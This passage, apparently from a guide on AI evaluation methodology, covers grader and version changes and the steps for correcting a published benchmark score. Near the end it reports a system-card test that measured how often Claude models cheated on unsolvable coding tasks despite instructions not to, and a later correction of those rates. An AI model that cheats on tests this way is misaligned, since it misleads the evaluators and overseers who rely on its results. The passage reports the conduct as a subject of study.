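| A changed grader, judge model or judge prompt | All grader tests, planted faults and known-score runs; regrading of all saved replies; a fresh audit |
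| A library upgrade | Known-score runs and simulation; a comparison of every table from the saved results before and after |
| A new prompt, time limit or provider | A small trial, then new runs for every model in the comparison |

When the judge model changes, Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* suggests starting with 50 to 100 human labels, then collecting more if the intervals are too wide to tell the systems apart.

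Version numbers help people notice most of these changes. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, each task has a version such as 3-A. The number goes up whenever a change to the scoring, data, prompts or settings could make results incomparable, and the letter changes when users have to call the task differently. MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning work, went from 3-A to 4-B in February 2026, partly because the time limit for each task rose to six minutes. A newer model tested on version 4 might score higher than an older one tested on version 3 only because it had more time.

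When an evaluation has changed between versions, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests either rerunning the older models on the new version or testing the newer model on the old one. If the new version fixed a fault, testing on the old one brings the fault back. If only the grader changed, regrading the saved replies is enough.

A change of subject model is easy to overlook because the code and its version number stay the same. The grader that rejected bold "Answer:" lines would have passed every check with a model that never used bold.

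### Correcting a published score

Suppose the team has published 65.0% for its subject model and 67.0% for the competitor, then discovers the fault with bold text. A sound correction has five steps:

1. Keep the raw replies, the old code and the old grades, and reproduce the published scores from them. If they don't come out the same, something besides the known fault has changed.
2. Write a test that fails because of the fault, repair the grader, and run all the tests.
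3. Regrade every saved reply from every model.
4. Publish the old and new scores together, as Necula did with the two Eurostat runs, and state the cause and how many grades changed in each direction.
5. Recompute the intervals and comparisons, then reread every sentence, caption and chart that depends on the old numbers.

Suppose regrading turns 18 of the subject model's fails into passes and four of its passes into fails. In those four replies, the model gave the right number and then replaced it with a wrong one in bold, which the old grader ignored. The new score is 404/600, or 67.3%. If the team had regraded only the failed answers, as the maintainers of CORE-Bench did, it would have reported 408/600, or 68.0%.

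The competitor never uses bold, so its score stays at 67.0%. The order of the two models has reversed, but a gap of 0.3 points is far too small to show which is better. The team should withdraw its claim that the competitor is ahead, and should not claim that its own model is ahead either.

Some corrections have to be made by hand, for instance when a reference answer is wrong. Inspect's *Log Files* describes a function that changes one grade, records who changed it and why, keeps the original, and recomputes the average. A public database can help correct a result that other people have already reused. Users of Evaluation Cards, for example, can flag a wrong number and cite a source, and the site keeps versions of its corrections.

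Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a result may need correcting after publication. One test gave the models coding tasks that they could not solve honestly and measured how often they cheated when told not to. Anthropic first reported rates of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. In September 2025 it corrected them to 19% and 7%. It noted the change in a changelog and gave the old and new figures in a footnote, but did not explain the error.

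The correction reversed the order of the two models, but Anthropic left the old conclusion in the table's caption. According to the caption, Opus 4 did best on this test and may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4, and the instruction reduced Opus 4's cheating by a factor of more than nine. The corrected figures in the same table give a factor of 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4.
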